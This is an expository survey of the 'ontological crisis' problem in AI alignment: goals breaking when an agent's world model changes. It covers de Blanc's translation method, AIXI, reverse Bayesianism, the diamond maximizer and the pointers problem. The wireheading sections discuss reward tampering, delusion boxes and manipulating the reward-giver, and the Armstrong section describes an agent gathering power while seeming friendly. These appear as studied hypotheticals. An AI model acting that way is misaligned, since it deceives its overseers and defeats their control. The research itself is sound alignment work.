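# Defining an agent's goals by computations so that they survive changes in its world model

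## How a goal can lose its meaning when a world model changes

An ontological crisis occurs when an agent's goal is stated in terms of one model of the world and has no clear value in the model that replaces it. This can happen to any agent that keeps learning while it pursues a fixed goal, because its new model may not contain the things the goal mentions. One proposed remedy is to state the goal in terms of facts about computations, namely which programs the world runs and what they output. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, 2021) is the most developed version of this idea.

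Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, counts as an agent any person or thing that acts in order to achieve a goal. Such an agent predicts the results of its actions with a model of its surroundings. The ontology of the model is the set of states or objects in which it describes the world. A weather model that records pressure and wind in each cell of a grid has one ontology, and a model that tracks every molecule of the air has another. (Philosophers also use the word for the study of what exists, a different and older sense.)

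The goal is usually a utility function, which assigns a number to each state of the ontology, with higher numbers for better states. A loss function reverses the sign, so lower is better. For each action, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible resulting state by its probability and adds up the results, then picks the action with the highest total. The utility function is defined only on the states of its ontology, so if the agent replaces that ontology, the function may not assign a number to any of the new states.

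### The temperature example

De Blanc's example is an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. In its ontology, the motion of atoms determines temperature, so its utility function is a function of how atoms move. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms have no sharp boundaries and are not basic constituents of the world. The new ontology may not include atoms at all. Physicists have a definition of temperature for quantum systems, but the agent's goal does not refer to it.

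*Ontological Crisis in Humans* (Wei Dai, 2012) describes the same failure in a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. The robot uses a world model of everyday objects with shapes and colours until a prankster upgrades the model to modern particle physics. The utility function then receives an input outside its domain and throws an error, which crashes the program that controls the robot. According to Dai, the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has worried that a real system in this position could do something worse than crash.

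Programmers could avoid this problem by freezing the agent's ontology, but de Blanc points out that an agent with a fixed ontology is not very powerful. He also observes that people can assign utilities by hand only in an ontology they understand, usually one they designed. They therefore write the goal early, for a simple model, but the agent later acts on a model that no person designed.

### Kinds of model change

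How much a new world model disrupts a goal depends on how the new model's objects relate to the old model's objects. In his philosophy master's thesis at the University of Tartu, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Rao Pärnpuu (2016) argues that people have treated a family of problems of very different difficulty as a single problem.

The easiest change for a goal to survive is one that adds detail to the world model. An agent whose model says that water consists of molecules might learn that those molecules consist of hydrogen and oxygen atoms. The old and new models describe the same substance, and a bridge law, which is a law containing terms from both theories, connects them. In the molecular theory of heat, for example, the average kinetic energy of an atom in a simple gas is (3/2)kT, where T is the temperature and k is a constant of nature. If an agent's old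 model treated temperature as a basic quantity and its new model contains only moving atoms, the agent can compute their average kinetic energy, solve for T, and keep using its old utility function unchanged.

The problem is harder when one old kind corresponds to several new ones, which philosophers call multiple realizability. The standard example is pain. A human and a chimpanzee can both be in pain while their brains are in quite different physical states, and a single brain may realize the same pain in more than one way. No single bridge law will work for pain, because it would have to list all these physical states, and nobody knows how to complete that list. Pärnpuu's other example is eye colour. Several gene combinations can produce blue eyes, and an agent that knew only one of them would report a definite number of blue-eyed people without noticing that it had left some out.

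Pärnpuu borrows the philosopher Paul Feyerabend's term "incommensurability" for changes in which a concept keeps its name but loses its content. Newton's physics and Einstein's both account for the motion of the planets, and both use the word "mass", but in Feyerabend's view the two concepts have no logical relation. Pärnpuu considers this the hardest case because neither bridge laws nor further observation will settle what the old term should now refer to. Feyerabend's claim is probably too strong for this example. Einstein's equations approach Newton's at low speeds, so Newtonian mass has a close but inexact counterpart in the new theory.

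Sometimes nothing in the new model corresponds to the kind of thing the goal refers to. Pärnpuu imagines an agent with the goal of finding his sister, though he has no sister, and another that medieval programmers built to wipe out witches because they believed witches caused disease. Once the second agent learns that there are no witches, its utility function returns the same value whatever it does, because every outcome contains zero witches.

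An agent in that position may still act if it keeps some small probability p that the old model was right. The expected utility of an action a is then p·U(a) + (1 − p)·c, where U(a) is the utility of a if witches exist and c is the constant value of a world without them. Since c does not depend on a, the agent ranks its actions by U(a) alone, however small p is, and so acts only for a world that it almost certainly does not live in. Pärnpuu reports a similar prediction by Yudkowsky about a machine whose goal refers to atoms. Given evidence of subatomic particles, the machine might conclude that the evidence is an illusion and optimize for other possible worlds in which atoms are still basic.

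People disagree about how severe this kind of change is. The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum, gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear example of an ontological crisis. Dai doubts this, because an ontology of gods, oneself, other people and dumb matter differs little from the same ontology without the gods, and both are far from an ontology of particles. A commenter on his post disagreed, arguing that something real but not fundamental can at least in principle be rebuilt out of fundamental things, while something unreal cannot. Dai is measuring how much the model changes, and the commenter is considering what happens to a goal that refers to the missing part. The commenter's measure seems better for an agent's goal. A believer who wanted above all to help the poor can still pursue that goal after losing faith, but one who wanted above all to please God cannot, although their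 models have changed in the same way.

### Three tests for a goal

These failures need separate tests because a goal can pass one and fail another. A goal is defined if it has a value in the new model, stable if that value does not change sharply without reason, and faithful if it still refers to what its authors meant.

An agent might have the goal of making two bells ring at the same moment. In Newtonian physics, any two events are either simultaneous or not. In relativity, the answer can depend on the observer's motion. The old meaning carries over well enough for bells in neighbouring church towers, because the towers do not move relative to each other and their shared frame of reference is the obvious one to judge from. For bells on two spacecraft flying past each other, there may be no single answer. The goal keeps its original meaning wherever it is defined, but it is not defined in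 every case.

A goal can also have a value in every model and still be unstable. For example, an agent might have to keep the length of a country's coastline above 1,000 kilometres. Each finer map shows inlets that the previous one smoothed over, so the measured length grows. The agent could meet its target by buying a better map, without any change to the coast. This sort of instability may be more dangerous than a total breakdown. Pärnpuu reproduces an informal ranking by Stuart Armstrong, another writer on AI safety, in which the worst outcome is a utility function that resembles the old one with a lot of noise added, because the change would be hard to detect. A function so scrambled that the agent cannot influence its value is among the least bad. The ranking is Armstrong's judgment, with no experiment behind it, but the reasoning is plausible because a total breakdown would be easy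 to see.

Pärnpuu also describes a goal that stays well defined when the agent's world model changes but doesn't capture what the agent's builders wanted. The builders want the agent to improve people's health and, believing that prayer brings health, score it by how effectively it says prayers. Even if the agent's model of medicine later changes radically, the score will be as easy to compute as before, though it never had anything to do with health.

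### Goals over the agent's own inputs

The simplest way to ensure that a goal always has a value is to define it in terms of the agent's sensory input. The agent may replace its whole model of the world, but its camera still produces the same kinds of images. De Blanc cites AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, as a design of this type.

Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI, an agent that repeatedly takes an action and then receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. In chess, the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. AIXI chooses actions to maximize its expected total reward over a fixed lifetime. Its hypotheses about the environment are all the computer programs that could produce its inputs from its actions. A program of length ℓ bits starts with weight 2^−ℓ, so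 shorter programs count for more, and AIXI drops any program whose output contradicts what it has received so far.

Hutter remarks that any ontology is implicit in these programs. One program might simulate atoms and another quantum fields, and the goal refers to nothing inside either of them. Suppose that only two programs remain, an atomic one of 10 bits and a quantum one of 13 bits (real ones would be far longer). Their weights are then in the ratio 8 to 1. If the atomic program predicts a reward of 1 for some action and the quantum program predicts 0, the expected reward is 8/9. The two programs have no objects in common, but both output rewards, so AIXI can average their predictions without translating between them. If later evidence rules out the atomic program, the goal does not change. No one can build AIXI as specified, because the calculation it requires is not computable, a limit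 that *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls the big crux. That limit does not affect the feature that matters here, which is that the goal is defined over a fixed set of inputs.

Even this goal needs a small repair before it is defined everywhere. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) points out that some of AIXI's programs stop predicting inputs after a finite time, and that no algorithm can find and remove all of them in advance. The probabilities of the next input can therefore add up to less than 1, and the paper discusses interpreting the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. In one example, a safe action gives a reward of 1 per step, and a risky action gives 2 per step but ends the interaction half of the time. Rewards count for half as much at each later step. If rewards after the end count as zero, the safe policy is worth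 1 and the risky one 2/3. Another common convention ignores the programs that have stopped and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. The risky policy is then worth 2, so the preference reverses. The fixed set of inputs determines what the goal is about, but someone still has to choose what value to assign when the inputs end.

De Blanc rejects the approach for a different reason. An agent's builders care about how it changes its environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, produced by an external system that the agent may try to manipulate. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes this gap with two functions. A supervisor observes the state s of the world and issues a reward u(s), but the agent receives d(u(s)), where d represents any change to the signal on the way. Because d is part of the world, the agent's actions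 can alter it. If the agent makes d return the maximum reward for every input, it achieves its goal as stated, but the reward no longer carries any information about the state. Researchers call this wireheading, after rats that neglected food to stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains through a wire.

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau argued in 2011 that an agent of this kind would make the change. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) sets out their reasoning. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the environment may contain a "delusion box" with which the agent can rewrite its own inputs. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r the average reward it would earn without using the box if the box exists. Using the box is worth at least P, since the box yields a constant reward of 1. Leaving it alone is worth at most rP + (1 − P). Using the box is therefore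 worth more once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is about 0.83 when r is 0.8, and the agent can push P close to 1 by exploring. Hibbard cautions that these arguments are not complete proofs. Ring and Orseau reach the same conclusion for an agent that seeks any goal stated over its observations.

Hutter was less worried. He thought AIXI would probably not drug itself by hacking its reward system, since it would die and collect little reward in the long run. This argument applies only to tampering that shortens the agent's life, and a delusion box need not shorten it. He also listed manipulating or threatening the teacher who hands out the rewards among the social questions about AIXI, many of which he called "essentially unexplored".

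Hibbard's own answer is to define utility over the model that the agent learns, so that the agent gains nothing by deluding its sensors. But the designers must then describe what they care about before that model exists, and the agent must later match their descriptions to structures in the model. Hibbard accepts that the agent may not find a match, in which case it fails or keeps searching. Because his proposal defines the goal in terms of the outside world again, it brings back the risk of an ontological crisis.

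De Blanc's method translates the old goal into the new ontology, so it must be repeated for every new model. Translation would be unnecessary if goals were defined in a vocabulary that stayed as fixed as the set of inputs but also described the world beyond the sensors. Kosoy and Appel propose computations as that vocabulary. In their framework, hypotheses can differ in their ontology of physical states, but every hypothesis also covers computations. It is far from obvious that facts about computations can describe a warm room or a person in pain well enough to define a goal.

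## Translating a goal from the old model to the new one

An agent can keep its goal through a change of model if it can match each state of the new model to states of the old one. De Blanc proposed a procedure for doing this, in which a programmer writes a utility function for one simple ontology and also gives the agent a family of other ontologies it might come to believe. The procedure would translate the function into every ontology in the family before the agent starts running. His paper works out the smallest case, with one old ontology, O₀, and one new ontology, O₁.

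### How the translation works

The procedure applies to finite state models, whose states the agent does not observe directly. At each time step the agent acts, the state changes, and the agent receives a sensor reading. The next state depends on the current state and the action, possibly with some randomness, while the reading depends only on the current state.

Two kinds of matrix specify a model completely. Each action x has a transition matrix Tˣ, with one column per current state listing the probabilities of the possible next states. The output matrix A has one column per state listing the probabilities of the possible readings. A subscript 0 or 1 shows which ontology a matrix belongs to.

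The translation map φ takes a state of the new ontology and returns a probability distribution over states of the old one. The translated utility function, U∘φ, gives each new state the average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities. If φ assigns probability 0.7 to an old state worth 10 and 0.3 to one worth 0, the new state is worth 7.

De Blanc sets three requirements for φ. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models are isomorphic, meaning that they differ only in those names, φ should match their states one to one. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should come close to a one-to-one match. The second requirement is a special case of the third, so it matters even though an agent gains nothing by moving to an isomorphic model. De Blanc defends the third by arguing that both models describe the same reality, so each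 should resemble it and therefore resemble the other.

To make this precise, he introduces a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones. Despite the notation, φ⁻¹ need not be a true inverse of φ. Together the maps should let each model simulate the other, a relation computer scientists call bisimulation. The agent can translate its current state into the old model with φ, predict the result of an action there, and translate that result back with φ⁻¹. The answer should be close to the new model's prediction. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings.

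De Blanc measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) ln(P(i)/Q(i)), where P is the true distribution and Q is an approximation to it. The divergence is zero when the two are equal. If P gives one result with certainty and Q gives that result probability q, the divergence is ln(1/q), which is 0.69 for q = 0.5 and infinite for q = 0. For a pair of matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of their columns. He then chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimize

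Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

In the two output terms, the formula in his paper has φ⁻¹A₀φ in place of A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹ in place of A₁φ⁻¹. Those products do not exist in general because the matrices have the wrong dimensions. The version above follows his prose, according to which A₀∘φ should be close to A₁ and A₁∘φ⁻¹ should be close to A₀.

### The corridor with an extra place

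De Blanc's test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and a move against an end wall leaves it where it is. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The transition matrix for moving right, T₀ᴿ, is:

| Place after the move | From place 1 | From place 2 | From place 3 | From place 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
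| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The matrix for moving left is its mirror image. The agent can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither, so the output matrix A₀ is:

| Reading | In place 1 | In place 2 | In place 3 | In place 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left end | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither end | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent then discovers that the corridor has five places. The new matrices follow the same pattern, with three inner places that look alike instead of two. De Blanc thinks the agent should still go to the right end. He would also accept, less readily, the place one step short of it, since the corridor is longer than the agent expected. The uncertainty arises because "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" are the same state in the old model. The utility function assigns 1 to that state but doesn't record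 which description the programmer had in mind.

He searched for the best maps by hill climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small changes that lower the total. The best φ from ten runs was:

| Old place | New place 1 | New place 2 | New place 3 | New place 4 | New place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
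| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old goal gives utility 1 to old place 4 and 0 to the others, so the bottom row is also the translated goal. The agent should stand in the fifth place, at the right end, as de Blanc expected.

This result is mostly due to the sensors. The fifth place always produces the reading "right end", which the old model allows only in place 4. If φ matched the fifth place entirely to any other old place, the old model would give that reading probability 0 and the penalty would be infinite.

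The even split of the middle place also follows from the penalties. Suppose φ matched that place entirely to old place 2. One step left from old place 2 leads to the left end, which φ⁻¹ sends to new place 1 with certainty. But one step left from the middle of the new corridor leads to new place 2, so the translated prediction would give the true result probability 0, and the penalty would be infinite. Splitting the middle place between old places 2 and 3 keeps every penalty finite.

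The fit is still rough. In the new model, a step right from the second of the five places leads to the third. The translated prediction gives the third place a probability of only 0.283 and the fourth 0.715, because the old corridor is shorter. The penalty for this prediction is ln(1/0.283), or about 1.26. De Blanc notes that an agent can nearly recover a state by translating it into the other model and back. This works fairly well for the old model's inner places, which return to themselves about 85% of the time. The new model's middle place returns to itself with probability 0.276 and is more likely to become either one of its neighbours.

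### What the method needs in order to work

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large ontologies. Even in the corridor, hill climbing found several local optima. The map above is the best of ten runs and has not been proven optimal. Different maps can translate the same goal differently, so the agent's new goal may depend on where the search started.

The method also requires the two models to have the same sensors and actions. De Blanc leaves open what to do if someone replaces them, and how to handle continuous models or models with time steps of different lengths. If one step in the old model took ten steps in the new one, comparing the models step by step would make the old model look wrong everywhere, even if it were a good summary.

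A deeper limit is that the criterion can't determine how to translate goals about things no sensor ever registers, because φ must depend only on structure. Suppose a locked drawer holds either a genuine banknote or a perfect forgery, and no action will ever open the drawer or change what is in it. The two states have the same transitions and sensor readings, so a map that swaps them scores as well as one that keeps them in place. An agent that wanted the note to be genuine could therefore end up wanting it to be forged. De Blanc's corridor avoids this problem because its ends produce different sensor readings.

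The third requirement covers only models that are nearly isomorphic, such as the four-place and five-place corridors. An atomic model and a quantum model without atoms are probably not nearly isomorphic. The minimization will return the best available map even if that map is poor, and de Blanc gives no threshold beyond which the agent should distrust it. A machine that makes diamonds would face this problem if its new model had no carbon atoms. Kosoy and Appel want goals that need no such map.

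### Smoothing the translated goal

A reader who replied to the paper in 2013 raised two objections. The smaller one was that an agent should not usually need to construct φ, because the evidence that changes its ontology also tends to provide the match between the old ontology and the new one. For example, special relativity limited the possible velocities and also gave physicists the rule for combining them. This is a fair point about an agent that learns as a scientist does, but it does not help with de Blanc's plan to translate the goal before the agent has collected any evidence.

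The larger objection was that U∘φ is probably not the goal the agent should want. Suppose a line has ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and the utility of a position is its number. The agent then learns that the line has a hundred positions, and φ maps each new position to the old one whose number is the new number divided by ten, rounded down. Under the translated utility, positions 40 to 49 are all worth 4, and position 50 is worth 5. The agent will walk to position 90 and have no reason to continue to 99, although the point of the original goal was to get to the end of the line.

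De Blanc's maps are random, as a commenter on the reply pointed out, so the translated utility does not have to jump. In the corridor, utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the four old places become 0, 1, 1.495, 2 and 3 for the five new ones, a nearly smooth slope. But φ is random there because spreading probability over more than one old place reduced the prediction penalties. The criterion has no term for smoothness, so the translated utility may not be smooth in other models.

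The replier's alternative starts from a prior over utility functions on the new ontology. The agent picks the function with the most prior weight that meets a constraint. For each old state, the average utility of the matching new states must equal the old state's utility. On the line, x/10 almost satisfies this. Its average is 0.45 too high for every old state (positions 40 to 49 average 4.45 instead of 4), so subtracting 0.45 satisfies the constraint without changing the agent's choices.

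The prior then has to encode what the replier called meta-preferences, or preferences about one's preferences. He suggested favouring utility functions that change little between states the agent can easily move between, that respect the symmetries of the world, and that a short, fast program can compute. Each of these seems sensible, but each can be wrong for a particular goal. If a robot must never cross a boundary, its utility function should change abruptly there, and a preference for smoothness would blur the boundary. The replier accepted that the mathematics does not settle such questions. If designers make an agent cautious about gambling with one resource and it later discovers another, nothing in the original utility function determines how cautious it should be with the second. The designers would have to supply good meta-preferences as well as a good goal.

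### When the translation goes wrong

Stuart Armstrong's *AI ontology crises*, an October 2011 LessWrong post, contains the informal ranking that Pärnpuu reproduces. Armstrong considers an agent whose goal is to maximize pleasure over time and whose world model changes from Newtonian to relativistic physics. He suggests that, depending on how this goal is translated, the agent might accelerate happy people to near the speed of light or forbid them to move.

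Relativity produces both results because a moving clock runs slow. At about 87% of the speed of light, a traveller ages one year while two years pass on Earth. If the translated goal multiplies a person's pleasure by the time that passes on Earth, a happy life of 80 years counts as 160 on a fast ship, so the agent should put everyone on one. If it counts the pleasure people have felt by a fixed date on Earth, travellers will have felt about half as much by then, so the agent should keep them at home. Both goals are well defined in the new physics, but they are almost identical at the speeds people normally move, so we could not tell from the agent's earlier behaviour which one it had adopted.

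Armstrong also explains his ranking. The agent might find the world incomprehensible and do nothing, but he thinks this very unlikely, since the agent's own observations and deductions led to the change. A utility function scrambled beyond the agent's influence, such as one that gave wildly different values to the detailed states of a chaotic system, ranks low in danger because the agent would probably become inactive. A scrambled function that the agent can affect is far worse, because the agent would still have reason to gather power while seeming friendly. People might at least notice how strange its aims were. In the worst case, the old goal plus a lot of noise, they would not have even that warning. With only a little noise the danger remains high, because human values are complex enough for small errors to matter, although safety precautions the designers built into the goal might survive.

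Commenters on the post doubted that the apparently harmless cases were harmless. One argument was that an agent that can barely influence its utility has a reason to acquire resources in case it later finds a way to have more influence, much like the witch-hunting agent that acts only for the unlikely world in which witches exist. Another commenter suggested that a component of the agent, such as the one that manages its memory, might keep pursuing its own narrow task after the main goal no longer guided the agent's actions. These arguments concern hypothetical designs, but they make it hard to rely on a broken goal to shut an agent down.

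The commenter who made the point about resources also questioned whether such an agent would change ontologies at all. If its designers write its prior and utility function in the same ontology, it can only consider hypotheses in those terms. It will either become more and more confused or find some way to describe new observations in the old vocabulary. Its goal will then always have a value, but that value may no longer match what the designers meant.

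### Growing awareness in decision theory

Economists and philosophers study a related problem called growing awareness. *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that* (Romanovskiy, 2022) describes the difficulty for a Bayesian agent, which represents its beliefs as probabilities and updates them on evidence. The agent gives a total probability of 1 to the possibilities it knows about, so a new possibility must start at 0. Updating can never raise a probability of 0, so a physicist who reasoned this way could never come to believe a theory that nobody had previously thought of.

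Karni and Vierø (2013) offered a rule for such cases in *Reverse Bayesianism*. In their framework, a state specifies which consequence each available act would have, so two acts with two possible consequences make four states. If the agent discovers a third consequence, there are nine states. If it discovers a third act instead, there are eight, because each old state splits in two.

The rule preserves the ratios between the old probabilities. Suppose the four original states have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the agent gives the five new ones 0.2 in total. The old probabilities shrink to 0.32, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.08, still in the ratio 4:3:2:1. The rule is called reverse Bayesianism because ordinary Bayesian updating would restore the original numbers if the agent learned that the new states were impossible. Karni and Vierø leave the choice of 0.2 to the agent. Chakravarty, Kelsey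 and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, show that the rule can determine all the new probabilities if the results of different acts are statistically independent and the agent knows how likely each newly discovered result is.

The rule has exceptions even for the mildest changes. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson describe a filmgoer who thinks tonight's film may be a thriller or a comedy, and then realizes its language may be easy or hard. She knows the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so she expects easy language, which she associates with thrillers. Suppose she first gave a thriller a probability of 0.5. If she now gives easy language a probability of 0.8, and thinks 70% of easy films and 30% of hard ones are thrillers, the probability of a thriller rises to 0.62. The ratio between thriller and comedy has changed although she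 has only divided these possibilities more finely, and she does not seem irrational. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that there is no general way to tell which beliefs should stay the same when someone becomes aware of a new distinction.

Other authors have tried to repair the rule. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out states that the agent had thought possible. Schipper (2025) shows that an agent with even a little doubt about its prior may appear to break the rule, and he extends the rule so that the agent can drop the prior altogether. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) has the agent first revise its set of possibilities and then extend its beliefs to the revised set. De Blanc's method similarly matches the states before it carries any numbers across.

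Karni and Vierø assume that an agent's ranking of lotteries over the consequences it already knew does not change when it discovers new ones, so the new utility function agrees with the old one on every old consequence. This constrains the agent's new values, but it presupposes that the old consequences still exist in the new model under the same descriptions. In one of their examples, a flashlight sits on a fast-moving source. Newtonian physicists thought its light could not reach the target at its usual speed, and later learned that it always does. They could describe that consequence all along, and only its probability changed. In an ontological crisis, the consequence itself may be missing from the new model, so the old utility function has nothing to apply to.

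Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, represent consequences that the agent cannot yet describe with a placeholder, "none of the above", which has its own utility. This utility is low for an agent that fears the unknown and high for one that finds it exciting. That may be a reasonable way to decide whether to explore, but it gives the agent no way to value what it finds.

Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, suggest that a person should defer to her better-informed future self. Someone deciding whether to become a parent cannot know what it will be like, but she may think there is a 60% chance that she will come to value it at 10 and a 40% chance that she will value it at −5. She should then value it now at 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4. The calculation assumes that she expects to change only through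 the growth of her awareness, that the probabilities of the relevant events will stay the same, and that she does not mind which of these values she ends up with.

The proposal works for people because their values change as their understanding does. Someone who becomes a parent, for example, will come to value the experience one way or another. But an agent whose utility function is defined only over the states of its old ontology does not gain new values by learning new physics. It could predict how its future self would value a new state only if it already had a method for translating its goal, and the prediction would be no better than that method.

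## Finding the intended things inside an unfamiliar model

An agent could also keep its goal through a change of model by searching the new model for the things the goal is about. An agent that wants diamonds would look for diamonds in the new model, whereas de Blanc's method matches every new state to an old one. This can work only if the agent knows some feature of diamonds that both models represent. Proposals of this kind differ mainly in which feature they rely on.

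### The diamond maximizer

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article in an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment, poses the problem as the task of writing a program that turns as much of the universe as it can into diamond. This goal seems easy to define, because the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The program has unlimited computing power, runs on a processor separate from the world it acts on, and never meets another agent like itself. With these simplifications, the main remaining difficulty is telling the program what to count.

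A programmer might fail to find the intended things in an agent's model because nobody knows what the universe is ultimately made of. A carbon nucleus has six protons, and protons consist of quarks, but quarks may consist of something still unknown. A programmer who knew the final physics could still fail if they didn't know how the agent's model represents it.

The problem of representation can be severe in AIXI, because only the outputs of its programs have a known meaning. One of these programs may simulate the world atom by atom, but in an unknown format. Arbital's most extreme example is a program that predicts well because it simulates a whole universe, in which a superintelligent civilization evolves and works out the predictions. To count diamonds, a utility function would have to find that civilization and decode its thoughts, and this would work only if the civilization had already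 counted them. Programmers could instead reward AIXI for seeing pictures of diamonds, but that would encourage wireheading.

One repair is to make every hypothesis use the same known format. Suppose the programmers understand atoms but have not yet discovered the nucleus. In their format, each atom is a token with a number for its element, followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to. Carbon is number 6, so the utility function counts the tokens numbered 6 whose list contains exactly four tokens numbered 6. The agent, which the article calls AIXI-atomic, considers only simulated universes of classical atoms, so the function has a value in all of them. The article also assumes the agent has rules of classical physics that somehow reproduce everything the programmers have observed, and a known way to compute the agent's webcam data from each simulated universe.

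The real universe is nuclear and quantum-mechanical, so none of the agent's hypotheses describes it directly. One hypothesis will still fit the results of quantum experiments. It describes a universe of classical atoms, some of which form an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. This is the simplest hypothesis the agent can consider that fits the results, though it seems absurd to us. The agent will therefore try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the imaginary computer. Its goal is still defined but no longer matches the intended one, and it is not obvious what the agent would do in our universe.

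AIXI-atomic behaves just like an agent that believes in universes made of quarks but gives them all the same utility, so it is in the same position as the witch-hunting agent. Writing the goal in terms of today's physics would avoid this particular failure, but physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century and may yet find something more fundamental.

A sensible agent would learn nuclear physics, conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons plus its electrons, and keep counting carbon atoms. Arbital's article calls this step utility rebinding but gives no formula for it. Rebinding is difficult partly because it can require a new value judgment. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and the old goal does not specify whether a diamond made of it counts. The article compares this with deciding how much to care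 about chimpanzees. People used to value whole human minds, and once they learned that minds have parts, they had to decide how much to value an animal that has some of those parts but not all.

### Searching a model for diamond

One of several research ideas in the article is to choose a hypothesis language that can express any environment but has a structure programmers can read. A dynamic Bayesian network, for example, records which variables influence which others over time. The hope is that the simplest accurate hypothesis in a rich enough language would already include diamond as a category, perhaps number 803,844 on a list. This could fail in the same way as AIXI-atomic. If the language has no natural way to describe the environment, the simplest hypothesis may encode some other program that simulates it, and the readable variables would then be parts of that program.

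Even with a readable model, the agent needs a way to pick out the right category, such as the carbon atoms in diamond. It could look for things that are bound to four similar things, but silicon atoms also fit that description, because silicon crystals have the same arrangement as diamond. A fuller description would require six small things of one kind near six of another and six of a third, with bonds in a tetrahedral pattern. That excludes silicon, but applied strictly, it also excludes carbon-13, which has a seventh neutron and makes up about 1% of natural carbon. The programmers would have to write the description before seeing how the model represents particles.

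Another idea is to show the agent labelled pictures and define diamond as whatever caused them. This requires a model that represents causes, and the agent must choose the right one, since the camera and the photographer also helped to cause each picture. Arbital describes another problem, which it credits to the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. If the agent is advanced enough to reason about distant superintelligences, those superintelligences could simulate many agents in its position, so that the most probable cause of its sensory data would be whatever they chose.

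The agent could ask its programmers whenever it was unsure, but it would first have to find them in its new model. If its goal describes programmers as beings made of carbon atoms, and the new model contains only quantum fields, the agent has the same problem identifying the programmers.

These problems could arise well before an agent discovers new physics. A realistic agent would think of an aeroplane in terms of wings when doing aerodynamics and atoms when doing chemistry. It would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it learned they were made of something unexpected. According to the article, we need a theory of probability over models with several levels of description, and nobody had proposed one even for agents with unlimited computing power.

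A commenter on the article objected that the whole problem was an artifact of the diamond example. The commenter argued that nobody would build a real system by writing its values by hand in a fixed ontology, and that an agent that had learned what "programmer" meant under its old physics could use the same learning method under its new physics. This is a good objection to hand-written definitions, and it changes the problem to whether a learned concept still refers to the right thing in cases its teachers could not check.

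### The pointers problem

Most of people's goals concern things they infer rather than observe directly. In a probabilistic model, a latent variable is one whose value the agent has to infer. John Wentworth points out in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that trees, cars and other people's happiness are all latent variables in human models of the world, while the raw data are light reaching the eye and vibrations reaching the ear. People also care about the true values of these variables. For example, someone who wants a missing friend to be happy cares whether she really is, even if he will never find out.

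Wentworth represents a person as an ideal Bayesian agent that maximizes expected utility and whose world model is a causal network. The utility function takes the model's latent variables as inputs. The agent works out parts of the model only when it needs them, so it can value the happiness of people it has never thought about. An AI that wants to help this person probably has a different and better model. Its predictions may be wrong if it uses the person's model, but its own model may not contain the inputs of the person's utility function. The pointers problem is to find which functions of which variables in the world, or in the AI's model, correspond to the latent variables in the person's model, and to say what "correspond" means.

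The usual ways of learning what someone wants do not avoid the problem. Suppose an AI shows a person pictures from several possible worlds and asks him to rank them. A mass killing in a remote country will lower a world's rank only if one of the pictures shows it, perhaps in a news report, so the AI may learn that he prefers mass killings to stay out of the news. The person could rank the AI's actions instead, but he would have to predict their consequences using his own model, and some actions might not fit into it. A premodern thinker could not have ranked plans for genetic engineering. Watching his behavior tells the AI only about the things he believes his choices affect, but he may also care about people whose lives he will never influence.

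A person may value something that has no corresponding variable in an accurate model, such as the happiness of ghosts. The goal is then undefined, and Wentworth's post, which sets out the problem without solving it, has no rule for such cases. Trees are a more hopeful case. The same pattern occurs in many places, and examining one tree tells an observer something about others, so even an alien with a very different model could notice this regularity and use it for prediction. Where such a regularity exists, a goal about it could be both defined and faithful.

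Commenters disagreed about who should supply the rule. One argued that the AI should adopt the person's utility function and also his prior, meaning the beliefs he would endorse on reflection. The AI would lose little by this if he would trust its evidence, because his own prior would lead to the same conclusions. Questions about things like ghosts would then be settled as he would want. The person's judgment does seem to be the one that should count, but the AI would have to learn how he would revise his concepts, which may be as hard as learning the concepts.

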